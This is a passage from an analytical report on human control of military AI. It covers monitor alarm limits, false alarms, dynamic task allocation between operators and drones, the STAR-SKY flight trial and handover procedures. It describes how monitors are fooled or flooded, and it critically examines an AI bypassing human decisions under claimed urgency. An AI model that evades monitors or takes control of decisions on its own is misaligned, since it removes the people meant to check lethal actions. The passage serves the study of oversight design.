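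A learned model can do better. The one in *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety rule within its next few steps. It caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged the same runs caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Letting it see the previous three steps improved detection slightly but increased false alarms. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that an unpredictable judge adds its own instability to the agent's, which is a reason to expect such trouble. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such judges to decide what a person should look at next, not to certify that a system is safe.

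For the illustrative mission, fixed rules should probably cover every condition that is individually necessary, such as a working stop order. A learned model could add early hints of trouble, as long as a broken rule still raises the alarm when the model detects nothing.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that human control lapses in 2% of the minutes of a mission. The monitor takes one reading a minute, catches 90% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In a six-hour watch of 360 minutes, about 7 would be bad and 353 good.

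- Correct alarms: 90% of 7.2 = about 6.5
- False alarms: 5% of 352.8 = about 17.6

Only about 27% of the alarms are correct, because good minutes far outnumber bad ones and a small error rate in the good minutes produces most of the alarms. Real monitors have the same problem. If only 2% of runs went wrong, about 14% of the alarms from the learned model in *SafetyDrift* would be correct.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of catching a bad minute twice is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of two false alarms is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. About 87% of alarms are then right, and there is roughly one false alarm per watch instead of 18. However, waiting delays the alarm by a minute and nearly doubles the share of misses, from 10% to 19%.

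How much that drawback matters depends on whether the seven bad minutes are consecutive. A rule that needs two alarms will almost certainly catch a single seven-minute episode, only a minute late, but it will miss almost all of seven separate one-minute lapses.

Errors are also rarely independent. If low sun on the cameras causes a false alarm, it can cause another a minute later. Suppose half of all false alarms repeat in the next minute, while the monitor still catches 81% of bad minutes twice. The share of alarms that are correct then falls from 87% to about 40%, and the watch has about nine false alarms. Misses persist for similar reasons. A monitor that measures only workload will miss a calm, careless operator every minute of the watch.

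A second alarm is more informative when it comes from a different kind of evidence. A fright may cause both a fast pulse and wide pupils, but a fast pulse and a run of unopened images are less likely to share an innocent cause. *GURU* cites a similar lesson from nuclear power, where engineers worry most about a software fault that every identical copy shares and use different designs to protect against it.

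### Setting the limit

Every monitor can catch more failures if it also raises more false alarms, so someone has to choose the balance. Let *p* be the probability that control has slipped, given everything the monitor shows. Let *M* be the harm that a timely alarm would prevent and *F* the harm that a needless one causes. Silence costs *p* × *M* on average and an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, so the alarm should sound when:

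p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1 in 21, or about 5%, so an alarm with a 27% chance of being right is well worth raising. If the two are equally bad, the limit is 50% and the same alarm isn't worth raising. For a drone crew over a quiet road, a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. For a Patriot crew with a missile apparently on its way, the two may be closer to equally bad, because a needless pause could get them killed.

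The same reasoning applies to whether to wait for a second alarm. Over the illustrative watch, waiting avoids about 17 false alarms but misses about 40 more seconds of lost control. If errors are independent and the delay does no harm, waiting is better unless missing a minute of lost control is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

How to weigh false alarms against misses is a moral judgement, and the commander should make it before the mission. Otherwise, people will tend to loosen the alarm limit as the hours pass, because misses, unlike false alarms, often go unnoticed.

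*Recursive Governance* (2026) instead starts from the number of false alarms that people will tolerate. Two in a six-hour watch would mean a false alarm in fewer than 0.6% of good minutes. A commander may find this easier than assigning a value to a life, but it sets no limit on misses. In the paper's approach, a moderate deviation only prompts a person to look, and the system isolates an agent only if the deviation is large or persistent. False alarms then do less harm, so the monitor can be more sensitive. *AgentTether* (2026) varies the limit with what is at stake, and is quickest to react to destructive actions and slowest when an agent is only gathering information. The illustrative monitor could likewise be strictest in the minute before a confirmation.

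The alarm limit must also be set from samples of the same size as the readings it will be used on. *Recursive Governance* reports a false-positive rate of about 90% when the limit came from samples of the wrong size. A limit that works for ten-minute averages will similarly raise many false alarms on one-minute readings, which vary far more.

A single limit also makes the alarm switch on and off repeatedly. In the illustrative mission, checking should take no more than half of the operator's time. If that share is rising by one percentage point a minute and a second operator needs five minutes to take over, the alarm has to sound at 45%. But readings in successive minutes might be 44%, 46%, 44% and 47%, and the alarm would start, stop and start again. If the alarm also moved tasks between people and machines, the tasks would go back and forth each time it started or stopped.

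The usual solution is a separate, lower limit for ending the alarm. If the alarm starts at 45% and ends only below 35%, those four readings produce one continuous alarm. A wider gap makes the alarm steadier but keeps the mission in its cautious state for longer. Sahoo's scheme has five levels of restriction with a single boundary between neighbouring levels, so a score hovering around 0.6 could repeatedly freeze and release the drones.

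### How people and enemies respond to alarms

With the one-reading rule, the illustrative operator hears an alarm about every 15 minutes, and nearly three in four are false. The operator will soon get into the habit of silencing it. Fewer alarms would help, and so would alarms that show which condition failed and what to do about it. If the operator doesn't respond, the alarm should go to someone else or start an automatic response. The F-16 pilot was unconscious and couldn't respond to either the cockpit warning or the instructor on the radio.

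Operators may also change how they work just to improve the indicator. Suppose the display shows that checking takes 48% of the operator's time. The operator can lower that figure to 32% and stop the alarm by cutting each check from 60 seconds to 40, even though this makes control worse. A monitor can guard against this by pairing readings that move in opposite directions, since hurried checks lower the demand but leave more of the older images unopened. A high approval rate can result from either good software or careless approval, so Richard and colleagues want a record of each rejection and the reason for it.

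Enemies may provoke alarms on purpose. Sahoo calls attacks that make a monitor restrict its own side's machines "denial-of-governance". An enemy might feed the drones strange data, create false evidence that a good sensor is compromised, or make a healthy drone look faulty so that the others isolate it. In the illustrative mission, a few lorries carrying lengths of pipe might be enough to flood the operator with flags.

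Sahoo suggests keeping the limits secret, varying them at random within an approved range and including such attacks in testing. Secrecy would also make it harder for operators to adjust their behaviour just to satisfy the indicator. But operators could no longer tell how close they were to a limit, and the log would have to record which limit applied at each moment so that investigators could reconstruct events. If every alarm grounds the drones, an enemy can ground them with a few cheap decoys, but it gains much less if an alarm brings in a second operator instead. Ignoring the alarm because the lorries are decoys would still be a mistake, since the operator really is overloaded and one of the flags may be a farmer's crane.

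## Choosing which tasks may move and who may move them

An alarm is of little use unless somebody has already decided what should change when it sounds. Often the change is to move a task from the operator to a machine or a second person, but tasks can also move from a machine to the operator. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, people who only monitored a fully automated task quickly got worse at it, so researchers introduced adaptive automation, in which the division of tasks changes during the work. It gave people small manual tasks from time to time.

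Rauffet lists four conditions from earlier research that must hold before tasks can move: the work consists of several tasks, the demands rise and fall, a machine can do some of what the operator normally does, and the operator is there to take part. The illustrative drone mission meets all four. But when the work ends in an artillery strike, it also matters which tasks move and who has the authority to move them.

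### Tasks that have to stay with people

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, would let machines carry out moral decisions but not make them. This rule is broad because van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, which include privacy and freedom as well as life. Choosing how low a drone flies over a village is therefore a moral decision. So is deciding to do nothing or to delegate the decision to someone else.

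If delegating a moral decision is itself a moral decision, then software that allocates tasks dynamically can't delegate one. It could switch on an autopilot when the operator is overloaded, but it couldn't give itself the job of confirming targets, however good it was at recognising launchers.

The rule is hardest to apply when a weapon acts long after it receives its orders, as the torpedo, the smart mine and the unmanned boat do. The torpedo only carries out a decision, but the boat must determine what counts as a threat and then attack it. TNO's researchers leave experts to judge whether a machine like the boat has real freedom to interpret its orders.

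A later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), comes closer to a usable test. The person giving the order must be able to foresee the situation and how the machine would behave in it. The researchers think the user of a Harpy, a weapon that circles looking for a radar with a specified signature, can pass. Its designers capped the flying time at two hours so that the user doesn't have to predict further ahead, and it isn't meant for unpredictable places such as cities. In the researchers' view, the fictional "slaughterbot", a small drone that hunts a person from a photograph of their face, fails because its operator is unlikely to know how it would treat lookalikes, bystanders and half-hidden faces.

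By that test, the unmanned boat might only be carrying out a decision in a closed stretch of sea where every contact is almost certainly hostile, but it might be making one in a fishing ground. So a list of tasks that may move should also include where and when they may move.

Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) divide tasks more finely in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. They take six "levels of autonomy in cognitive control" from Lundberg and Johansson and recommend who should hold each. The last column applies their advice to the illustrative mission.

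| Level | Who should hold it | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical action | Machine, under human supervision | Steering a drone |
| 2. Adjustments within limits | Shared; a person sets the limits | Flying slower when the road is busy |
| 3. Standard procedures | Machine; a person handles exceptions | Fetching the older image of a flagged vehicle |
| 4. Values and trade-offs | Person | Deciding whether to confirm a launcher near the market |
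| 5. Goals | Person, with the machine tracking progress | Deciding what the battery is there to hit |
| 6. Understanding what is going on | Person, with the machine combining the data | Realising that the slow lorries are a funeral |

The levels help divide a job that looks like a single task, such as checking a flag. A machine can find the older image and search for a second source, and the operator can interpret them. But the levels aren't independent. A flag that marks a vehicle as a launcher already suggests an answer at level 6, much as the symbol on the Patriot screen did. If the machine also chooses which older image to show, it influences the level 4 decision while formally doing a level 3 task. The commander could reduce this influence by fixing the choice in advance, for example by requiring the most recent clear image that is at least a month old.

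### What starts a change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify triggers separately from the changes they cause, which is helpful because the same trigger could lead to a milder change than moving a task. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) notes that a system can also change its interface. In the illustrative mission, the system might shrink the video from drones that have nothing to report.

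A mission event is the simplest trigger. For example, the rule that a second person must confirm any vehicle near the market could take effect when the market opens at noon. Everybody knows in advance what will happen, but an event nobody anticipated won't trigger anything. Falling performance is a broader trigger, since a growing queue or a run of unopened images can start a change whatever the cause. By then, however, some checks have already gone wrong. Body signals may give an earlier warning, but they are noisy and don't show much about why the person is strained.

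A prediction could come earlier still. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* reports that software can learn to predict short swings in the workload of operators managing a simulated drone fleet, based on recent events and the operators' recent actions. In the illustrative mission, a much cruder forecast might be enough. If a drone at the far end of the road counts vehicles heading towards the search area, the software can estimate the number of flags ten minutes ahead without measuring the operator.

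Some evidence on which triggers work best comes from *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), which combined experiments from 2000 to 2025. It found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust was healthier when the trigger was an event or the person's own state, and when they could see what was changing and quickly override it. Switching triggered by performance was riskier. If it was opaque or badly timed, it could erode trust, narrow people's attention or keep them from maintaining their skills. These studies concerned industrial work, where nobody is trying to set off the trigger.

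Rauffet's group tested a workload trigger on a task closer to a military one. It repeated its simulated drone search with 24 people and added aids that switched on according to their measured workload. At high workload, the screen flashed unread messages and areas without drones. At overload, the machine also sent drones to those areas, marked reported targets on the map and carried out inspections.

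Compared with people who had done the task without aids, these participants detected a larger share of the vehicles, handled messages better and followed their instructions more closely. They also spent less time at high workload, but their time in overload didn't change significantly, even though the machine did the most for them in that state. Nor did they neutralise significantly more vehicles. Rauffet's explanation is that people who find more targets give themselves more to do. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so differences between the groups might account for some of the results.

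That explanation should worry a commander who expects adaptive automation to protect the operator's time. If the automation helps the drones find more vehicles, the operator may have more flags to check and just as little time for each.

### Who decides that a task moves

Automation is *adaptable* if the operator chooses when the machine takes over a task, and *adaptive* if the machine chooses. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, contrasts both with *static* automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, which never adjusts to the pilot's workload.

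Letting operators choose gives the decision to the people who have to live with the result, but it also gives them another task. Vogl and colleagues warn that this can intrude on pilots who already have too much to do. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research finding that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they judge their own workload and performance, and that letting operators choose improves overall performance only to a limited extent. Preferences may also differ between operators, so a level of automation that suits one might be a poor default for another. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) studied how people's control of their own attention affects the level they prefer.

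A machine can choose which tasks to move without adding to the operator's work, and in some settings it does so well. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes studies of air traffic controllers who performed better when brain signals triggered the assistance. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* cites a civilian experiment in which people and a robot finished faster when the robot handed out the work, and concludes that teams were more efficient when the robot set the pace. This is a good argument for letting the machine allocate tasks in a factory but a poor one in targeting, where the officers in Gaza complained that the machine set the pace.

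In an arrangement between these two, the machine can recommend a change and leave the decision to the operator. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale that shows how much the person's control depends on the details. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it goes ahead. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

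Levels 5 and 6 are almost the same for an operator with time to read the message, but they have opposite results when an overloaded operator doesn't respond, because silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. Level 6 is probably acceptable for switching on an autopilot, where the operator's silence may be the best evidence that help is needed, but it would be a terrible way to transfer the confirmation of targets.

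*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* describes another compromise, in which the machine switches tasks only in special circumstances, such as a hard time limit, and the operator chooses the rest of the time. The commander should define those circumstances before the mission, because if the machine decides what counts as special, it also controls when it gains authority.

### Plays and work agreements

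Much of the difficulty comes from asking a busy person to make a complicated choice. A "play", a term borrowed from team sports, is a set of changes that the team has agreed and practised beforehand and can start with one command. In the illustrative mission, a play named "busy road" might put every drone on a fixed route, have the software fetch older images and call a second operator. The first operator would only have to recognise the situation and press a button.

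*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let one person switch between four modes of control, from fully manual to high-level plays. The results were promising, but participants wanted to combine several modes within one task. This seems reasonable, since an operator might want to steer one drone by hand towards a suspicious lorry while the others follow the play. The paper also reports an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which rapid replanning by the machine overloaded operators and worsened the whole system's performance. A machine that suggests a new division of tasks every minute could have a similar effect, even if each suggestion is sensible.

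Plays describe what the team will do together. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) propose "work agreements" to restrict what each machine may do alone. These are sets of obligations and prohibitions that apply in a stated context. One example obliges a ground robot to notify its human partner when it detects a potentially hostile target. Another forbids a particular drone from flying above a village. Agreements can also set the division of tasks or the level of human involvement. They can last for one manoeuvre or for the whole life of the system. Either side may propose an agreement, and the other may accept or reject it.

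They also want machines to be able to object to an order. A drone told to return to the command post might reply that its battery is too low, or that the route would bring it under fire, and suggest an alternative. An operator could find this valuable, but each objection takes time to read. The commander might therefore allow objections in a few listed cases and have the drone obey in the others.

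Like any prior control, agreements made in advance can go out of date, and they don't keep the operator informed. In the group's surveillance example, drones guard a small base by themselves and involve the commander only when something unusual happens. The commander has little to do for most of the watch, so when a drone needs help, the commander must first find out what is going on, often with little time.

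### Four patterns for sharing a moral task

A machine can still take part in a moral task, as long as a person makes the moral decision. TNO's team design patterns are reusable ways of arranging this, each describing who does what and in which order. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate some of them with a drone that surveys an area at low altitude and might come across civilians.

**A person takes over when a moral issue appears.** The drone flies its planned route by itself while the operator watches. When the operator sees civilians, the operator decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough inspection or send it higher to protect their privacy. The drone handles most of the flight, but this pattern works only if the operator notices the civilians and is ready to step in, and an operator with 80 flags an hour to check may do neither.

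**A person decides beforehand.** Before take-off, someone forbids the drone to fly low over civilians. The drone follows this rule, so the operator has nothing to decide during the flight. But the drone has to recognise civilians, and the rule may no longer suit the situation later in the day. According to the 2025 TNO paper, a funeral procession that nobody expected would reveal a failure to anticipate and could mean a loss of control.

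**A person decides both beforehand and at the moment.** A rule limits what the machine may do, and a person makes the final decision with the latest information. The illustrative mission uses this pattern for strikes. The commander sets the area, and the operator confirms each launcher. This pattern gives the most protection of the four, but it takes up the operator's time when there is least to spare.

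**The machine alerts a person, who decides.** The machine looks for signs that a moral decision is coming and alerts the operator when it finds one. This could help an operator who can't watch every drone. A market marked on a map is easy to detect, but a line of slow lorries is much harder. An operator who gets used to alerts may also stop looking for anything the machine hasn't flagged.

Soldiers may have good reasons to prefer deciding beforehand. TNO invited eight soldiers to work with dog-shaped robots in a virtual-reality search and rescue mission. Several said that human control was important but shouldn't require them to approve many of the robot's activities, so the researchers suggested more prior control. The soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. A rule set in advance doesn't solve that problem, so the robot would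 still have to report its position and activity.

Real missions will probably need a mixture of automation levels. In *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), experts compared three patterns for an uncrewed naval vessel. One delegated tasks at the same level throughout, another delegated goals at the same level throughout, and the third used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the third pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technical reality. Their judgement was about the designs and is not evidence that crews keep better control with the mixed pattern.

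The illustrative mission might combine a rule against confirming anything inside the market, a software warning when a flagged vehicle is near it, and a human decision on every flag. Relying on the operator to notice the problem unaided would then be only a last line of defence.

### The STAR-SKY trial

Few experiments have tested dynamic task allocation in a combat mission. One of the newest is a pilot study by Paul and colleagues at the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their system, STAR, is meant to recommend whether a person or an AI should do each task. STAR-SKY tests the idea in a flight simulator.

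Each participant flew a simulated Rafale fighter. Their written orders were to strike several ground targets in limited time, refuel in the air after the second strike, avoid air defences and stay out of no-fly zones and a neutral country. They also had to handle radio messages and use information from a drone. Before the mission they had ten minutes of free flight and ten minutes of practice on a simpler version.

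The participants then flew in three modes:

- **Reference:** the participant flew without any assistance.
- **Manual:** the participant could switch on a simplified autopilot for altitude and heading.
- **Dynamic:** an AI recommended taking over, and the participant accepted or refused. If the participant accepted, the AI controlled altitude and heading and could fly to the next goal.

The paper's introduction also describes an automatic mode, in which the AI takes control under preset criteria, but the six sessions didn't include it. Each participant flew the three modes in the order listed, then repeated them. Participants wore a smartwatch, a chest strap and a forehead sensor that measured blood oxygen in the brain, while a small radar tracked their heartbeat and breathing without contact. After each flight, they filled in questionnaires on workload, stress and awareness of the situation.

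| Average result | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Time | 10.4 min | 10.5 min | 9.3 min |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Perceived complexity (out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

All the results except the time in manual mode improved with more assistance. Even alertness rose, although people often become less alert when a machine does more. Perhaps having to accept or refuse the AI's advice kept the participants involved.

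However, Paul and colleagues don't report how many people took part or whether the differences were statistically significant. The group seems to have been very small, because many of the averages appear to be multiples of one-eighth, as they would be if four people had flown each mode twice. If each flight had three targets, participants would have missed eight of 24 strikes without help, three with the autopilot and two with the AI. These counts are only inferred from the averages, but if they are right, participants missed just one fewer strike with the AI's advice than with an ordinary autopilot.

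The fixed order is an equally serious problem. Paul and colleagues think that repeating the modes helped to manage learning effects, but each flight with the AI still came two sessions after the corresponding unaided flight. Practice would have to add about 12 percentage points per session to explain the whole difference in performance. That is a large gain, but not an absurd one for people who had only 20 minutes of training and flew the same mission six times. The best check would compare the first flight with the AI to the second unaided flight, which came straight after it. If performance fell without the AI, practice could hardly have caused the improvement. The published averages combine both rounds, so readers can't make this comparison.

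The trial also does not settle who should start a change. In one mode, participants switched on the autopilot themselves. In the other, the AI recommended its own takeovers, and it could also do more than the autopilot once it had control. The AI mode's better results might come from the timing of the takeovers or from the AI's greater abilities. A fairer test would use the same autopilot in both modes and change only who suggests switching it on.

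The AI took over flying, not the choice of targets, so the results at most support moving tasks from the bottom of the six levels. They also concern performance more than control. The paper doesn't report how often participants refused the advice or whether they had good reasons. This gap is common. Tielman and co-researchers (2024) note that designers of variable-autonomy systems lack metrics for addressing meaningful human control systematically. Even performance may not improve. A meta-analysis cited by Gao and colleagues found that people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that they gained less on decision tasks than on creating content.

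### May the AI bypass the human?

Paul and colleagues write that STAR preserves active human control, but that in urgent situations it may allow AI "to bypass human action selection and assume direct control" for the sake of the mission and safety. They don't specify which actions this covers.

The strongest case for a bypass is the F-16 whose software pulled it out of a dive while the student pilot was unconscious. The pilot would have died if the software had waited for permission. A bypass is easy to defend for actions like that, and for stopping a weapon from firing.

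A bypass for attacking is much harder to justify. How urgent a situation appears depends on how the machine classifies it. In the Patriot case, a wrong classification created a false deadline, and a bypass rule would also have removed the people who might have questioned it. The machine can also create urgency by producing targets faster than anyone can check them, so a rule that lets it act when time is short would gradually let it act all the time.

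Even an evasive turn can involve more than flying. In the simulated mission, an AI might dodge a missile by crossing into the neutral country. Turning the aircraft is a level 1 action, but weighing the pilot's life against a border violation is a level 4 trade-off, which Paul and colleagues reserve for people. They could resolve this conflict by having the commander decide beforehand whether the AI may cross the border to save the aircraft. The AI would then be carrying out a human decision when it turns, which is all that TNO's rule allows.

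### Moving tasks according to trust

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose that team members, human or machine, continually rate one another on capability (whether a teammate can do the task and is free to do it), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it puts the team's goals before its own and stays within moral and legal limits). Tasks move between teammates as these scores change. If the most suitable teammate has a low score, the task might go to the next most suitable one.

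STAR also tries to match tasks to abilities, but the ladder would let a machine lose a task because of how it has behaved during the mission, which is an attractive feature. If one of the drones in the example keeps flagging crane lorries, the operator could stop relying on its flags but still let it fly its route.

So far the evidence comes from a simple computer simulation in which four software agents find their way through a maze. It showed that the combined score rises and falls as intended, but not that moving tasks on this basis helps a human team. The paper's numbers also illustrate the danger of a combined score. An allocator that used only the totals would treat two of the agents as equals because their abilities each added up to 9 points, even though one could gather tokens perfectly well and the other couldn't gather them at all.

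Integrity is even less suited to being added into a total score, since no amount of speed should make up for a drone that ignores the boundary of its area. Baber and colleagues partly recognise this, because they would pass a task to another teammate only if that teammate is likely to stay within the team's moral, ethical and legal limits. It would be simpler to require teammates to meet those limits and rank only those that do. The same requirement should apply if the software rates the operator poorly. The job of confirming targets could then pass to another qualified person, but not to the software.

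### What to do about the busy road

In the illustrative mission, checking the busy road's 80 flags an hour would take 133% of one operator's time. The drones already fly on autopilot, so the operator has no steering left to hand over. The table compares four other responses, again with invented numbers.

| Response | Checking load per operator | Effect on control | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
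| Add a second operator | 67% | Every flag gets a full check, but each person sees only half of them | Operator, with the commander's standing permission |
| Slow the search to three-eighths of its pace | 50% | Every flag gets a full check, but much of the road goes unsearched | Operator |
| Hold flags until the operator is free | 100% | Nobody fires without a check, but flags go out of date and the operator has no slack | Automatic, if old flags expire unconfirmed |
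| Let the software discard 50 of the 80 flags | 50% | Nobody fires without a check, but the software decides which vehicles no person sees | Commander, before the mission |

Adding a second operator harms control least, though 67% is still above the 50% limit. Whether that matters depends partly on how the two divide the work. If each takes half the road, a flag waits about a minute on average, twice as long as at the limit. If both take the next flag from a single queue, a flag waits only when both are busy, and the average wait falls to about 25 seconds, slightly less than with one operator at 50%. But with a shared queue, neither operator gets to know one stretch of road, and each might miss a slow procession that someone watching the same place would notice.

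Military crews already share control in this way. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the Reaper drone, which a pilot and a sensor operator fly together with help from a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may know only part of the situation, provided that together they know all of it and keep talking. However, *Always in (partner) action?*, a flight simulator study, suggests that teamwork may improve performance only when people are in the right state of mind for it.

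The machine could help both operators without judging any vehicle. If it fetched the older image and searched for a second source, and this saved 20 seconds per check, one operator working alone would still have a load of 89%, but two would have 44% each. Combining a second operator with this help is the only option considered here that brings the load below the limit while every flag gets a full check and the drones keep searching at full speed.

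Slowing the search is the best choice if no second operator is available, or until one arrives. It preserves control completely, assuming that the number of flags falls in proportion to the road searched. The military risk is that a launcher on the unsearched part of the road may fire on friendly troops. The commander should therefore give the operator permission in advance to slow the search, so that the operator doesn't have to argue for it in the middle of a surge.

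While flags are held, nobody fires on an unchecked vehicle, but the operator may later approve a target on information that is no longer true. An operator who works without a break can check only 60 of the 80 flags, so the queue grows by one every three minutes. After nine minutes, a new flag waits three minutes for its check, by which time the launcher may have gone and another vehicle may have taken its place. A held flag must therefore expire, or the operator must look at a fresh image before confirming it.

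Letting the software discard flags is the most tempting option and the hardest to judge. If 10 of the 80 flagged vehicles are real launchers, an operator who keeps to the 50% limit and picks 30 flags at random would miss about six of them. Software that discards the 50 least likely flags might miss only one, and a person would still confirm every strike.

Nobody would know about the launcher the software missed. The software's scores are least trustworthy when the traffic is unusual, which is often when there are too many flags. The remaining flags would also be right more often, nearly one in three instead of one in eight, which might encourage the operator to check them less carefully. The operator could review five randomly chosen discarded flags each hour, but that sample would have only a 10% chance of including the missed launcher, so it would take many missions to discover that the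 software was discarding the wrong vehicles.

Under TNO's definition, choosing which vehicles to ignore is also a moral decision, because soldiers may die if the software ignores a launcher. The clearest exception is discarding a repeated flag for a lorry that the operator rejected a few minutes ago, provided the software can reliably recognise the lorry and nothing about it has changed. In that case, the software is only carrying out a decision that a person has already made.

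## Handing a task over, and what to do when nobody can take it

In the illustrative mission, the best response to the busy road was to bring in a second operator. For the first few minutes, however, the second operator may have authority to confirm targets on half the road but know almost nothing about what is there. A handover passes a task to a new holder, along with the authority and information needed to do it. It has to prevent a gap in control during those minutes, while both operators adjust.

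### The handover step by step

Suppose the second operator is to take the eastern half of the road. The handover could have six steps.

1. Warn the second operator which task is coming and when. Without a warning, the second operator is surprised and starts reading at the moment when they ought to be acting. The sign is a long pause, or a first command sent to the wrong drone. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* cites an experiment in which drivers responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual warnings, so a message on a crowded screen is probably not enough.
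2. Brief them on what the screen doesn't show, such as the crane lorries, the market at noon and the flag that is half checked. People leave out what has become too familiar to mention. The new operator then spends a minute on a lorry that the first one rejected ten minutes ago.
3. Check that they are ready. A "ready" button only shows that someone is willing. It is better to ask which flag has waited longest and what lies nearest to it. Questions like these would interrupt an operator at work, but the incoming operator isn't responsible for anything yet.
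4. Transfer the task and the authority at the same moment. If this goes wrong, the task has two holders or none. Two holders send one drone conflicting orders. With no holder, a flag gets older while each operator assumes the other has it.
5. Confirm the new arrangement aloud and on both screens. Otherwise one of the operators may be wrong about who, or what, is now doing which job.
6. Watch the first few checks. The first operator should stay available for several minutes, because the new one may look settled and still be skipping the older images.

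The transfer is hard when the operators are in different places. If the second operator's acceptance gets lost on the way, the first operator still believes the task hasn't moved. No number of further acknowledgements over an unreliable link solves this, because each of them can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. A practical answer is to keep a single register at the battery, naming one operator for each half of the road, and have the battery refuse confirmations from anyone else. The operators may still disagree for a few seconds about who is in charge, but only one of them can authorise fire.

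Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the machine is doing. Suppose the first operator presses "track" and hands over a drone that is circling a lorry. The second operator assumes that the drone is on its fixed route, but it follows the lorry out of the search area. The signs of mode confusion are commands that have no effect or would make sense only in another mode, and a computer can log both. Mode names can also mislead. Someone taking over the Patriot battery in its "autonomous mode" might easily have thought that it was firing by itself, when it was only cut off from headquarters. A display that shows what the drone will do next would be safer than one that shows only the mode's name.

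Tasks can also move too often. If a new holder needs two minutes to understand the road situation and the task changes hands every five minutes, the holder is catching up 40% of the time. Using separate limits for starting and ending an alarm reduces this switching. Requiring a new holder to keep the task for a minimum time, such as ten minutes, before it can go back would reduce it further, with an exception for a holder who can't continue.

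### Why a person who was only watching needs time

Most published measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews them and finds no single takeover time that fits all situations. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average time varied between studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. According to the review, times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, which researchers use widely.

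Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* collects experiments on how much notice a car should give. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, their situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers in more urgent situations had their hands on the wheel before they understood the traffic. They reacted sooner but handled the car more roughly, and the whole takeover, including the recovery afterwards, took longer.

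A likely reason is that people who steer keep checking their understanding of the situation, since each small correction shows them whether the car or drone is where they thought it was. People who only watch get no such feedback, so they may not discover that their understanding is out of date until they have to use it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review which concluded that drivers respond to a takeover much as they would to an emergency while driving by hand, and that in the most promising models, drivers gather evidence until they have enough to act on. A driver who was reading email when the warning sounded starts with very little evidence. The problem may extend to teams, since Gao and colleagues cite research in which teams of people and AI responded to unforeseen events more slowly than all-human teams.

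The drivers' takeover times shouldn't be applied to military operators. A driver mostly has to brake or steer, with the road in plain view, whereas the second operator has to learn which vehicles matter and why, on a road they have never seen. The driving figures are more useful as a warning that people start to act before they understand the situation well enough to make an informed decision.

### How early the warning has to come

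Call the warning time the interval between the first detectable sign of trouble and the moment when the new holder must be in control. The handover can work only if:

warning time > detection delay + takeover time

In the illustrative mission, the drone at the far end of the road gives ten minutes' notice of a surge. The monitor takes up to two minutes because it waits for a second alarm, and the second operator needs another five. The handover therefore takes up to seven minutes, leaving at least three.

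If the far drone is away refuelling, there is no warning before the surge, and the first operator has to manage alone for seven minutes. At 80 flags an hour, about nine arrive in that time, but an operator who spends a full 60 seconds on each can check only seven. The other two go unanswered, which is a small loss if the commander has already said that silence never counts as approval.

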